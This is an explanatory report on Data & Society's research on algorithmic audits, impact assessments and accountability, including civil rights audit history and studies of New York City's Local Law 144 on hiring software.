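# Data &amp; Society on algorithmic audits and accountability

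## What Data &amp; Society means by audit, assessment and accountability

Data & Society is an American nonprofit research and policy organisation that studies how data, automation and AI affect people's lives. Its founder, danah boyd, now holds a chair at Cornell University, according to Palfrey's *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), a notice of her latest book. Janet Haven is the executive director. The staff do social science, much of it in the field, but they also take a position on how it should be used. Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out the goal of shifting power away from the tech industry and toward communities that see ungoverned technology as a threat.

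A few people have done most of Data & Society's work on audits. Jacob Metcalf, a philosopher by training, has written on how to structure accountability for AI. He is now an affiliate rather than a staff member, according to his Data & Society page. He also founded the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, where researchers try out impact assessments with affected communities. Meg Young now leads the lab. Ranjit Singh directs the AI on the Ground programme. Briana Vecchione, a technical researcher, has studied the history of audit methods, the gaps in auditors' software tools and companies' compliance with audit rules. Her current research is mostly about people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

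In October, Data & Society and the think tank Roosevelt Institute (2026) announced three residents who will examine how public policy should shape investment in generative AI. Audits are no longer central to Data & Society's work on employment. Its *Our Impact* describes two studies of Local Law 144, the New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of certain hiring software, and then a shift toward how AI affects workers on the job.

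Data & Society's clearest statement on terms is its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023), which policy analyst Serena Oduro signed with Singh and Metcalf. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, had asked the public that April how anyone could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA, 2023). It received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). Data & Society's response opens by distinguishing audits, assessments and certifications.

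### Three ways to examine a résumé screener

Suppose a company buys a program that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. Data & Society has long worried about such programs. *Algorithmic Accountability* (Caplan, Donovan and colleagues, 2018), a primer for members of Congress, lists résumé sorting first among the decisions that people hand to algorithms.

The comment defines an audit as a study of how a system functions within its own parameters. The auditor needs a benchmark, which can be a developer's claim, an independent standard, the terms of a contract, or a criterion set by a researcher or a field of research. If the vendor claims that high scorers become good employees, an auditor can compare the scores with later performance reviews. An auditor can also compare the rates at which the program passes men and women. Neither comparison would show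 whether the performance reviews were fair, whether recruiters ever overrule the score, or what happened to the people the program turned away.

Those matters belong to an impact assessment, which is a study of what a system does, or could do, to the people, communities and environment around it. Someone assessing the screener might interview recruiters and rejected applicants, and learn that people who took years off to care for a parent have stopped applying. The comment calls for assessors to measure such findings against norms fixed beforehand, such as human rights, distributive justice or a community's own expectations of fairness. The assessor would need an audit to establish whether the scores predict good work, because interviews can't show that. According to the comment, audit results will usually form one part of an assessment.

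A certification is a statement by an independent body that a system, or the process behind it, has met criteria the body has published. It is mainly used in purchasing. An employer can announce that it will buy only a screener with a certain fairness certificate, so vendors know in advance what they must build. The employer would learn nothing from the certificate about harms that the criteria leave out.

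Audits of hiring programs often use a standard based on one of two ideas from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means taking a protected trait, such as race or gender, into account in a decision. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes between groups, even if the process does not use the protected trait or intend to discriminate. A screening program that lowers women's scores because of their gender is an example of disparate treatment. One that does not use gender but rewards an unbroken work history, and so passes fewer women, has a disparate impact. An auditor can look for disparate impact by counting who passes from each group, without examining how the program works. To find disparate treatment, the auditor has to inspect the inputs, or change only the gender on an otherwise identical résumé and see whether the score changes.

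The comment also sorts audits by who does them and when. A first-party audit is internal, and the developer can run one at any time while building the system. In a second-party audit, an auditor, typically one the company hires, examines the system before release. In a third-party audit, an independent actor or researcher examines it after release. For the résumé screener, the vendor's own engineers can see the training data and still change the design, but they choose what to test and who reads the result. A university researcher who sends made-up résumés through the live system is independent of the vendor but may never see the code, and the program has already rejected real people by then.

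### Who answers to whom

Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, so none of these studies is accountability. The actor is responsible for a system and must explain it. The forum can question the actor, judge the explanation and impose consequences. A vendor facing a discrimination suit is an actor before a forum, because the judge can order a remedy. If the same vendor posts an audit report on its website, readers can evaluate it but cannot make the vendor do anything.

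Data & Society's writers have described accountability in different ways. In *Primer*, written for a workshop, Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd (2014) called it "fundamentally about checks and balances to power". Caplan and colleagues defined algorithmic accountability more narrowly, as the process of assigning responsibility for harm when an algorithm's decisions lead to discriminatory and inequitable outcomes. They added that an accountable system includes a means of redress.

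boyd had meanwhile warned against mistaking openness for accountability. In remarks for a European Parliament roundtable in 2016, which the institute adapted as Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, boyd used the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the OpenSSL code in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on that code, anyone could read it, and thousands of skilled computer scientists worked with it. Nobody found the flaw until 2014. And in that case everybody agreed on what the code should do. With fairness, boyd argued, people have not settled what they want. Where they have, engineers can act on it: boyd pointed to computer scientists who altered the training data for hiring algorithms so that race and gender no longer showed through proxies, and who took their definition of equal opportunity from US employment law.

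The 2023 comment treats publication as more useful than boyd did, calling public technical documentation an "initial foothold" for outsiders. The two positions are compatible, because the comment also calls for a legal right for the public to inspect systems and demand changes. But a reader who takes only its call for documentation is relying on the measure boyd thought would do least.

### Auditing without a standard

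The 2018 primer gives the institute's earlier view of auditing. Caplan and colleagues noted that independent auditors had looked for discrimination in finance since the 1970s. They thought auditors could do the same for algorithms, and blamed the small number of such audits on the lack of industry standards or guidelines for assessing social impact. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had proposed holding automated decisions to the same standards as equivalent human ones, and a group of industry and university researchers had proposed that a social impact statement accompany the sale of each product. Meanwhile, journalists did much of the auditing by feeding inputs into closed systems, recording the outputs and inferring the rules that linked them, sometimes with help from academics and whistleblowers.

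The primer's main case is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Northpointe's staff and researchers at Florida State University tested it and found that it predicted reoffending about equally well for defendants of different races. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often than black defendants.

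Both findings can be true at once. Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, reoffended | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, reoffended | 8 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low-risk | 8 of 44 (18%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

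In both groups, 60% of the people with a high rating reoffend, as do 20% of those with a low one. But more people reoffend in group A than in the other group (44 against 28), so the program gives more people in group A a high rating, including far more of those who don't reoffend. An auditor who checks what a rating predicts will therefore pass the program, while one who counts false alarms will fail it.

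Northpointe replied to ProPublica by restating the statistical merit of its tool. The primer concluded that there was no standard definition of algorithmic bias and no mechanism to hold the company to one. A standard would have established what the auditors should measure, but somebody would still have needed the power to act on their findings. So instead of audits alone, the primer called for enforceable policies, with auditing before and after a product reaches the market and standardised assessments of potential harm.

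### Where an audit stops

By 2023 there was some guidance, including a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Companies had also adopted voluntary practices such as disparate impact reporting. Oduro, Singh and Metcalf welcomed these efforts but called them scattered. The lack of a standard is also not their only objection to relying on audits.

They argue first that audits "will always be a largely technical exercise", useful mainly to the people who build and maintain a product. If every large employer in a town bought the same program to screen job applicants, an audit could show residents how often it wrongly rejects qualified people. But residents may also want to dispute whether one program should screen applicants for all of those jobs, and an error rate would not give them a way to do that. The authors assign that dispute to impact assessment.

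"Always" is too strong, because the comment's own definition allows a researcher to audit a system against ethical criteria. ProPublica did roughly that with COMPAS, which led to a public argument about racial fairness in the courts. It is easier to defend the narrower point that an audit can supply evidence for such an argument but does not give the affected people a place to make it or oblige anyone to listen.

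Another problem is who controls the test. Developers will inevitably assess their own systems, the authors write, but it matters whether developers alone choose the metrics. A vendor could define its hiring screener as a tool for warehouse jobs and test it only on those, while a hospital uses it to pick nurses. A regulator who deals only with developers may come to depend on them to both define and measure harm. Companies may also withhold results that make them look bad unless they commit to publication at the outset.

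Hiring an outsider does not solve the problem either, because even a formally independent auditor may need a good reputation with industry, or with regulators friendly to it, and may soften its findings to keep one. The authors suggest other sources of funding for auditors, or pooled resources. Researchers who study audits face this difficulty too. Data & Society's profile of Briana Vecchione lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among the supporters of her work, along with the National Science Foundation and private foundations. But the institute says it refuses any money that would compromise its independence.

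Most of these objections apply equally to impact assessments. A company can choose the questions in an assessment, pay the assessor and withhold the report. The comment's warning about withheld results is about assessments. Only the complaint about technical narrowness is specific to audits.

### Using them together

Data & Society's comment to the NTIA says that each practice, including auditing, has a role, that none can fill every role, and that "they should all work together" to let the public contest harms. Other critics came closer to saying governments should drop audits. The AI Now Institute, another research group, argued in 2023 that audits and access to data "should not be the primary policy response to harmful AI" because they leave the imbalance of power between large tech companies and the public untouched. The Center for American Progress (2023) quoted that passage in its own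 comment to the NTIA. Data & Society's comment shares the concern about power but gives audits a larger place.

During development, the screener's vendor would document the model and its data and test the model. An auditor would check it before release. Once an employer had connected it to a real hiring process, evaluators would study the whole process, including the recruiters, because a score that does little harm as advice can do a lot when nobody questions it. The authors stress that an impact assessment should come early enough to change the design. Under US environmental law, federal funding for a project can trigger an assessment before work begins. Organisations can do a privacy impact assessment at any point before launch, and critics complain that the results come too late to change anything. After release, independent researchers would audit the screener in use, and assessors would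 compare its actual effects with the ones they had expected.

Under the comment's proposal, a federal agency would oversee this process. It would receive developers' documentation, require consultation with the people a system might affect, make developers address harms that changes in design or deployment could reduce, and publish parts of the record. Workers or applicants could go to court if a company skipped a step. These arrangements would provide the forum that COMPAS lacked. The comment proposes starting from the law that already governs each sector, which for a résumé screener is employment discrimination law.

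The plan does not fully support the comment's most ambitious argument, that communities should be able to contest whether a system is desirable at all. The agency's power over developers extends only to harms that a redesign or a different use could lessen. If residents object to automated screening as such, the comment gives them consultation, published documents and perhaps a lawsuit over procedure, but no stated power to refuse. The plan was also untested. Its reasoning drew largely on environmental and other regulation, and the comment asked the government to fund research on how far audits and impact assessments increase accountability and reduce harm.

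## What earlier audits show: civil rights testing and reviews of AI audits

American social scientists and civil rights groups have run audit studies since the 1970s, so there was already a long record on whether audits lead to accountability. These field experiments measure discrimination by sending matched testers or applications to real decision makers. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) asked what people who audit algorithms could learn from them. Vecchione was still at Cornell University at the time. They take much of their history, with acknowledgment, from an earlier overview by Cherry and Bendick and apply it to software.

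### From community surveys to invented applicants

In the 1940s and 1950s, US civic organisations worked with researchers to document race relations. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed information about how often discrimination happened. In a community self-survey, residents organised the study and did the interviews, with training from researchers. Some groups later met the businesses they had studied to discuss the results. A 1951 manual explained why residents did the research: "Knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge." Its writers expected people who had done the research to be more willing to act on it.

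Vecchione and colleagues place this work in the tradition of participatory action research, in which researchers design and carry out a study with the affected people and aim at practical change as well as knowledge.

By the 1970s there were civil rights laws to enforce, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests of the housing market. Community groups and local researchers carried them out. The tests showed that discrimination against black renters and buyers was common across the country, and they influenced federal policy.

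These partnerships then faded because they took a lot of work and universities gave researchers little reward for them. Social scientists also came to expect more statistical rigour than in-person tests could easily supply, since two testers of the same age with the same story can still differ in ways that nobody records. By the 2000s, many employers and landlords were also taking applications online. Researchers turned to correspondence studies, which use fictional applicants on paper or online.

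The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers got four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names.

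Vecchione and colleagues mistakenly report that black applicants were about 50% less likely to get a callback. White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, which means black-sounding names got about a third fewer. The gap is still large. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did.

A few researchers could now run a very large test of discrimination. They no longer needed anyone from the communities concerned to take part.

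### One stage of a longer process

Bertrand and Mullainathan called their own outcome measure crude because it recorded callbacks rather than jobs. Vecchione and colleagues turn this into a general warning. They cite an analysis by Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the callback. There is still an ethical reason to stop at the callback, because a tester who goes to an interview may take a real candidate's place, while an extra résumé is only a small burden on an employer.

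People who audit software can make the same mistake by testing a program apart from its users. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have set the confidence threshold to 99%, as the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU had used the default of 80% and replied that real users probably would too.

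Vecchione and colleagues want more audits to test how systems are actually used from end to end, including what people do with the output. They cite research on judges who followed risk assessment software's recommendations inconsistently, which may have reintroduced bias by race and age. An audit that broad would overlap with what Data & Society's 2023 comment calls an impact assessment, so the two are less distinct than the comment's definitions suggest. No audit can detect some kinds of discrimination. For example, auditors can't send a made-up application for a job that an employer fills through friends.

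### What experimental control gains and loses

Matched résumés give good evidence of disparate treatment, because only the name can explain a difference in callbacks. But many of the algorithms used in hiring do not take race or gender as an input, so an auditor has no such field to vary. Most algorithmic audits of discrimination therefore look for disparate impact, and the vendor can reply that the groups differed in education or experience. (A program that reads the whole text of a résumé, name included, is open to the older kind of test.)

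Tight control also has a drawback. Vecchione and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument that a researcher cannot change a person's race or gender in isolation while everything else about them stays the same. Amazon once abandoned a recruiting program that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", although gender was not an explicit input. An audit that changed only a box marked "gender" would not have exposed this bias. In 2021, Vecchione and colleagues knew of no algorithmic audit that had experimentally varied such indirect clues.

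An auditor who gives up control must also say whose data went into the test. Suppose a hiring program passes only applicants who have worked three years without a break. If 60% of the men and 60% of the women in the test group meet that requirement, the pass rates match. At an employer with more applicants returning from maternity leave, the same program might pass 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

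HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The 2020 report found no "bias" in the assessment but gave no details of the dataset it used. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that this omission may be a habit from controlled experiments, where researchers make the applications match, so readers can infer the data. An employer reading the HireVue report could not tell whether the result would hold for its own applicants.

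### Findings without a culprit

Social scientists usually want to know how much discrimination there is in a labour market, while people who face it may care more about which employer is responsible. In an unpaired study, researchers send white applicants to some employers and black applicants to others, then compare the totals. This can be statistically efficient, and employers are less likely to suspect a test, but no employer sees both applicants. The result, which Cherry and Bendick called "villainy without villains", can show discrimination across the market but not which employers are responsible.

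Even a paired study may provide little evidence about any one employer. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83% of advertisements led to no callbacks, 111 led to more callbacks for white names, and 46 led to more for black names. That imbalance is far too large to be chance, but with four résumés per advertisement, nobody could tell which of the 111 employers had chosen by race.

Algorithmic audits have an advantage here because they usually examine a system with a name and an owner, which identifies, in the terms of the 2023 comment, the actor who should answer. Unlike the older tests, though, they may not include a person who can describe what happened. Vecchione and colleagues admire audits that supply both, such as ProPublica's work on COMPAS, which combined statistics with the stories of individual defendants. They think this combination is more likely to change policy, but they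 don't measure whether it does.

### When users do the testing

Early auditors treated partnership with community groups as a goal in itself, as important as the published report. Vecchione and colleagues look for ways to restore that partnership. European data protection law, for example, lets people request the data a company holds on them, which they can donate to researchers. Companies can also pay users to report bias, as many already do for security flaws.

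Sometimes users start an audit themselves. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps. New York State's Department of Financial Services investigated and eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing.

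In another case, a student posted pictures to show that the video service Zoom was cutting off a black colleague's head when he used a virtual background. Twitter's software then cropped the previews to show only the white face. Other users tried it with their own photographs and got similar results. Twitter, which had already done an internal bias audit of the system, said it would look at the cropping again and give users more control over previews.

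Vecchione and colleagues credit such audits with finding cases that a company's own auditors overlook and with involving far more people. But volunteers don't sample systematically or control the comparison, and their data may be poor. The Apple Card complaints were enough to start an investigation, but household anecdotes could not establish a pattern. The cropping test was much easier to repeat, since anyone could upload another pair of faces. Rejected job applicants are less able to run an audit than either group, because they rarely see their own score, let alone anyone else's.

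The authors suggest that researchers could take users' findings as leads and test them systematically. Researchers could also recruit a representative panel, but the authors doubt this would involve a community as the early surveys did. Data & Society later tried closer partnerships in impact assessments.

### Which audits had consequences

The 2021 paper weighs trade-offs between designs but does not test whether any of them holds a company accountable for harm. After moving to Data & Society, Vecchione joined a study that came closer to that question, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). It reviewed who audits AI and looked for evidence of what happened after the audits.

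They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. They read the proceedings of some conferences by hand and searched larger libraries for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". They also chose non-academic examples from journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies and companies' own reports. For each, they recorded the purpose, the methods and any documented effect, such as press coverage, a fine or a change in the product.

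Academic auditors seldom presented their work as a way of holding anyone responsible. Among audits of a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias in some form and 14% mentioned accountability. A third of the abstracts for "ecosystem audits", which also examine the people and institutions around a system, mentioned accountability, but there were only 15 of these audits. Few academic papers called for a specific change, and their effects were often unclear.

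Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. They looked at ProPublica and The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies. Work by the two outlets contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience tool for housing advertisements. Civil society groups also got results, often through the courts. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmically determined cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

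In each of these cases, somebody with legal authority acted. That fits the distinction between an actor and a forum, but it makes it hard to tell how much the audit contributed. In Idaho, a lawsuit stopped the cuts. HireVue said after ORCAA's audit that it would stop analysing faces, but only once a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

The comparison between professions is weaker still. The academic sample includes hundreds of mostly obscure conference papers, while ProPublica and The Markup are two of the most prominent outlets in the field, so the average paper will look ineffective beside their famous investigations. News organisations also publicise what their stories achieve, while consultancies and commercial law firms keep much of their work confidential. Birhane and colleagues looked for effects in audit reports and news coverage, so they would tend to miss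 changes that a client made quietly. They acknowledge that the influence of academic work may take years to appear.

A review like this can show how audits by people with no formal power have sometimes led to consequences, but not what share of audits do so or whether a university researcher who copied a journalist's methods would get the same results.

The paper still draws practical advice from the cases. It finds that audits were more effective when they named a target and made specific demands, and it mentions the criticism that ORCAA's report on HireVue was too general to support such demands. It also concludes that an audit's timing and the type of auditor matter less than its goals, scope and communication. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's high ranking of journalists, but its legal examples do show how much auditors in one profession can vary. Foxglove, a non-profit legal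 group, helped stop the UK Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications, while Luminos.Law, which advises companies, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential".

### What auditors have to work with

The same five researchers also studied auditors' tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms and government agencies. The researchers also collected 390 tools, counting checklists, databases and written guidance as well as software, and sorted them by the stage of an audit they serve.

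| Stage of an audit | Tools | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Discovering harms | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Advocacy | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
| Getting access through the operator | 12 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
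| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets |

The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. A summary table gives slightly higher figures but ranks the stages in the same order. By either count, there are about five times as many tools for setting standards and analysing performance as for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy. Of the tools for standards, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, and six help affected people take part in setting the standard. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports.

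In interviews, auditors described problems that a count of tools would miss. They said they spent much of their time working out what a dataset contained and cleaning it, and the researchers found no tool made for that part of an audit. Many could not get data. One auditor from a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," and added that companies usually gave access to people willing to praise the technology.

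Collecting data without a platform's permission is risky. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers. It first implied that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but dropped that claim when the commission called it inaccurate. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that an exemption from the US anti-hacking law would help more than access on a platform's terms.

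These complaints are better evidence of a problem than the counts. A shortage of tools for communication may mean only that auditors use ordinary websites and the press. One of the listed advocacy tools is Westlaw, a general legal database. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional contacts and then through referrals, mostly in North America, so the interviews can show that auditors in quite different jobs struggle to get data, but not how common the problem is. The collection of tools ends in September 2023 and consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations.

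Better tools would also leave some obstacles in place. When discussing what happens after an audit, practitioners talked about a lack of funding. One said that people who design audits should give as much thought to "the consequences and penalties that accompany these audits", which are for lawmakers to set.

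## New York City's hiring law as a test of mandatory audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain hiring software without a published bias audit can owe $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. No government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before, so the law gave researchers a chance to study what happens when audits are compulsory. Data & Society staff joined two studies of the law's first months, one of employers' websites and one of the auditors.

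### What employers must do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must have the tool audited every year by an independent expert with no financial stake in the company or the result. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races, and combinations of the two, but leaves out age and disability. Employers and agencies must post a summary of the results online. They must also tell applicants about the tool and how to ask for an alternative, although they don't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

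The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, because the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere. Employers must obtain the audit, but most lease their tools, so they usually have neither the code nor the training data.

The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible disparate impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit.

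For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study led from the ACLU, object that the law's measures do not represent how employers use these tools.

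### Who decides whether the law applies

The statute covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

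Suppose two employers buy the same résumé screener. One bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on a recruiter's reading of the résumé, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and doesn't need one, because the score no longer outweighs everything else. The second employer decides for itself that it is exempt, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Data & Society had warned the department about this while it was drafting its rules. According to its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the vast majority of products on the market sort and score candidates, but people still make the final decision. Data & Society therefore suspected that most job seekers scored by an algorithm would have no protection.

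For *Auditing Work*, a joint study with Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments from the last round of rule-making. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test. Industry asked the department to keep it, and the department did. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so Data & Society's researchers were testing a law they had already criticised, which is a good reason to look closely at how they counted.

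### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), including Vecchione and Metcalf, recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. The list consisted mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, but it also included popular internship providers and employers whose audits the team had already found. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

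| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students found the search frustrating, and 69% of the documents they took for audit reports were something else. Employers had mixed the reports in with privacy notices, diversity statements and audits of other kinds.

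These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer without a visible report may not use a hiring tool, or may use one but not know about the law or have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be withholding an audit as a legal risk, or may have posted one somewhere the students didn't look. The paper also points out that employers can send notices by email or mail, but this explains only missing notices. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no tool from one that is breaking the law by withholding the audit of a covered tool.

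Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. The term describes what the public can know, not what an employer has done. To calculate a rate of non-compliance, a researcher would need to know how many employers the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Even some of the 18 may have had no duty to publish. One posted its audit under a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

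Twenty-six employers answered the emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. They may be right.

The sample is also limited because employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, and shops or warehouses may use these tools differently. The search took place within five months of the start of enforcement, when the auditing business was new. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. On the other hand, including employers with known audits would have raised the count. I would therefore not treat 5% as an estimate for the city, but a missing report would be hard to interpret in any sample.

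### Good results, and doubts about them

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios between them. Nine ratios were below 0.8. (The paper also gives 96% as the share above that line, but 377 of 386 is nearly 98%.)

These reports rarely show hiring software failing the four-fifths rule, but Wright and colleagues write, drawing on the interviews for *Auditing Work*, that in auditors' experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers asked about the report.

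Employers have a financial motive not to publish their audit results. At one violation a day, the largest fine for not publishing is $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff.

None of this proves that employers are hiding bad results. Vendors know the four-fifths rule and may build their products to meet it. An employer with good figures may also be more willing to accept that the law covers its tool. The employer that took down its report may have stopped using the software in New York. The auditors were describing their own clients, who may not be typical.

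Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 each. If 9 in every 386 ratios were low and these were spread at random, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one. The later figure shows that many employers publish some unfavourable numbers, but it can't show what the others withhold.

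Missing data may be a bigger problem than missing reports. In 83% of the 116 audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. For example, if 50 of 100 applicants from one group advance and 45 of 100 from another, the impact ratio is 0.9. But another 50 applicants may not have given their race. If they all belonged to the second group and none advanced, that group's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 0.3, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If they all advanced, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

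Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

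The rules also let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Auditors may also use made-up test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found one case in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so nothing could be learned about the tool from the result.

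### The auditors' side

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 to find out how the audits worked. The interviewees did four kinds of work, and some did more than one. Some prepared companies for an audit, for instance by organising their data. Others carried out the audit and wrote the report, advised clients on reducing bias, or certified that somebody else had done an audit properly.

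Auditors disagreed about whether one firm should both audit and advise a client. Some saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit. Others thought an auditor should only give a grade. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 requires only that the auditor have no financial stake. A few employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor and called it independent.

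Auditors commonly had trouble getting data. Their client was usually the employer, but the vendor held much of what they needed and had no obligation to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never recorded race or gender and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. Auditors often guessed these traits from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because women make up half the country's population.

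The rules gave little guidance on which applicants to include. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. The study does not cover the large management consultancies because they were not doing this work. Auditors also gain from a law that covers more employers, so their complaints about its scope are partly about lost business. Their accounts of guessed genders and selective data are more convincing because they make the auditors' own product look worse.

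Groves and colleagues make four recommendations to other governments. Audit laws should put duties on developers as well as employers, require action after a bad result and give priority to job seekers. The laws should also define their terms and measures clearly, and in favour of the people the tools affect. Governments should set standards for auditors and supervise them. Auditors should have easier access to data, and legal protection when they collect it.

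### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Job seekers can hardly report a breach they cannot see, and those who tried might not have got through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that conducts these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

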